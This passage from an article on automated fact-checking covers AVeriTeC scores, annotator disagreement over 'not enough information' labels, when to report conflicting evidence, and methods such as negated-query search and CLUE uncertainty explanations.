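These scores look worse than they are. Only 42 of the 1,000 claims had the first label and 17 the second, so a score of 0.06 on the second label is a single claim. To earn a point, a system had to give the right verdict and retrieve more than half of the facts in the annotators' evidence. Under that rule, the winning system scored only 0.40 on refuted claims and 0.18 on supported ones. The models also had to run on one graphics card in under a minute per claim. Some teams never predicted the two rare labels, because favouring "refuted" raises the overall score when 72% of claims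 are refuted.

Poor retrieval explains some of the low scores. In *How Robust Are Automated Fact-Checking Systems?*, Usmanova, Iklassov and colleagues (2026) tested models on AVeriTeC and three other datasets. Accuracy rose by 14 to 22 points when they replaced the retrieved evidence with the annotators' evidence.

But retrieval is only part of the explanation. The AVeriTeC organisers also had people judge a sample of the evidence that the systems had retrieved, so that people and systems were judging the same evidence. The systems had answered "supported" or "refuted" in 70% of the cases where people found the evidence insufficient, and in 88% of those where people found it conflicting. Judging from the percentages, the samples were probably only 37 and 17 cases, so the figures are rough, but they are consistent with the results from question answering.

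Models can recognise a conflict when that is their only task. In *ConflictScore* (2026), GPT-5.4 mini found 90% of the conflicts in a collection of five datasets and was right about 96% of the cases without one. On the part built from contentious questions, it found 97% of the conflicts but wrongly reported a conflict in 14% of the cases that had none. In AVeriTeC, models may therefore have less trouble noticing disagreement than choosing a rare label when "refuted" is available. Asking about conflict in a separate step before the verdict might help.

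### When experts disagree about the label

People also find it hard to decide when to use NEI. Reisle and colleagues had experts label pairs of claims and evidence from the cancer database CIViC. The experts agreed on 77.9% of the labels, and 88.1% of their disagreements were between NEI and another verdict. That means they split over NEI in about 19.5% of all cases and between "supports" and "contradicts" in only about 2.6%. Most of their disagreements were about whether the evidence was enough for a verdict, rather than which way it pointed.

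The 77.9% isn't a limit on what a checker can score. Suppose it is the average agreement between two annotators, that each is right with probability x, that their mistakes are independent, and that two who are both wrong choose the same wrong label. Then

x² + (1 − x)² = 0.779,

which gives x ≈ 0.87. Each annotator would match the correct label 87% of the time, close to the 89% that the team's fine-tuned model scored. A model can also score above the agreement rate by learning the conventions of a particular dataset. A score near 90% therefore doesn't mean that the model judges evidence better than the experts do.

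This calculation assumes that each claim has a correct label, but many of the disagreements were about the standard of proof. Some experts accepted a detail that a reader could reasonably infer, while others wanted the text to state it. Suppose a claim says that zelmorin helped adults, and the passage mentions only "patients" at a clinic that treats adults. The correct label is "Supports" under the first standard and NEI under the second. Most such claims have one correct label once the guidelines specify a standard, but until then it is arbitrary to call either annotator wrong.

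No guideline will cover every inference, so some claims will remain borderline. Testers can keep every annotator's label and report two scores, one for the claims on which annotators were unanimous and one for the rest. On the disputed claims, they can accept any verdict that at least one qualified annotator chose. If a checker then fails mostly on the unanimous claims, borderline labels aren't the main reason for its errors.

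Discarding disputed claims makes a test too easy. AVeriTeC kept a claim only if two annotators independently gave the same verdict, and discarded it if a second pair also disagreed. This makes the remaining labels more reliable, but it probably removes many claims with thin or mixed evidence, and may be one reason so few claims with conflicting evidence were left.

### When to say that the evidence conflicts

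"The evidence conflicts" is a better output than NEI when it changes what the user does next. A user who sees NEI may look for more sources or conclude that nobody has studied the question. If two large trials have conflicting results, the user should instead compare the trials or rewrite the sentence, for example by changing "zelmorin prevents migraine" to "trials of zelmorin have had mixed results", which the same evidence does support. Software that fetches more text after every NEI would also waste effort on a dispute that another abstract is unlikely to settle.

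However, there is a good case for merging the two labels. In both situations the author can't use the claim as written, so confusing them does less harm than a groundless "supports". A rare label is also hard to score, as AVeriTeC's 17 claims show, and hard to define. AVeriTeC's own label mixes conflict with cherry-picking. One of its examples is the claim that the United States had succeeded in reducing greenhouse emissions in previous years. Emissions were lower in 2017 than in 2007 and then rose in 2018. The claim leaves out the 2018 rise, but the sources don't disagree.

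Whether studies conflict can also depend on the wording of the claim. A Cochrane review that Polzak and colleagues reproduce combines two trials of the cholera vaccine Shanchol. One found 76% fewer cases among vaccinated people and the other 45% fewer, a difference far too large to explain by chance. The trials disagree on whether the vaccine prevents three-quarters of cases, but both support the claim that it reduces cases.

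A simple rule for detecting conflict will therefore withhold some good verdicts. In the system Pavlíček and colleagues tested, the model must answer "conflicting evidence" whenever it finds passages on both sides, regardless of how strong each side is, and the software replaces any other definite verdict with NEI. This rule would withhold a verdict on the pair of studies with ratios of 9 and 1/2, which together make the claim 82% likely.

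The best compromise is to keep three verdicts for scoring and add a `reason` field that records which of the four cases applies. Old benchmarks then remain usable, since Pavlíček and colleagues also count "conflicting evidence" as NEI on datasets with three labels, and the user still learns why there is no verdict. The checker should report a conflict only if each side could settle the claim alone but the two together leave it unsettled. With even odds and a threshold of 0.8 in both directions, the supporting evidence needs a ratio of at least 4 and the opposing evidence a ratio of at most 1/4. Ratios of 9 and 1/9 would therefore count as a conflict, while 3 and 1/3 would count as weak evidence on both sides.

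### Finding and explaining the disagreement

A checker can report a conflict only if its search finds evidence on both sides. Searching with the words of the claim tends to favour texts that agree with it. In *Contradiction to Consensus*, Biswas and Uzuner (2026) search Wikipedia, PubMed and Google for both the claim and a negated version of it. With PubMed as the source, adding the negated search raised accuracy on SciFact by 0.4 to 2.4 points across five models.

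The gain may be small because some of the negations mean the same thing as the original claims. For example, the language model that wrote them turned "5% of perinatal mortality is due to low birth weight" into "95% of perinatal mortality is not due to low birth weight". A search for "low birth weight" and "perinatal mortality" without a percentage would be more likely to find a source with a different figure.

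The system also shows how confident the model is in its verdict when it reads each source separately, and treats a wide spread in confidence as disagreement. This can mislead because if PubMed has a clear answer and Wikipedia barely mentions the subject, the confidence will differ even though no source contradicts another.

Sun, Warren and colleagues (2026), in *Explaining Sources of Uncertainty in Automated Fact-Checking*, try to tell the user where the uncertainty comes from. Their method, CLUE, starts with the probabilities p that the model gives to the three verdicts and measures its uncertainty as the entropy,

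u = −Σ p log p.

Like a bare probability, this number doesn't show where the uncertainty comes from. A model that splits its probability equally between "supports" and "contradicts" has an entropy of 0.69, and so does one that splits it equally between "supports" and NEI. To trace the uncertainty to the text, CLUE uses the model's attention, the internal weights that link words to one another, to find pairs of phrases that influenced the answer. A second model labels each pair as agreeing, disagreeing or unrelated. The first model then gets the three most important pairs and writes an explanation that refers to them.

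Human raters found these explanations more helpful and informative than ones from an ordinary prompt. It is less clear whether they describe the real source of the uncertainty. Sun and colleagues tested this by inserting extra words into the input and checking whether the explanations mentioned the words that changed the model's uncertainty most. On a scale from −1 to 1, where 0 means no relationship, the ordinary prompt scored between −0.13 and −0.03, and the best version of CLUE reached only 0.10. The explanations also covered at most 44% of the phrase pairs that the model was told to use.

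The tests used open-weights models with 9 to 14 billion parameters, and stronger models might follow the instructions better. CLUE also needs access to a model's weights, which most commercial services don't offer. Any checker can instead show the strongest passage on each side, with the size and design of the study it comes from. The user can check these against the sources, unlike a model's explanation of its own uncertainty.
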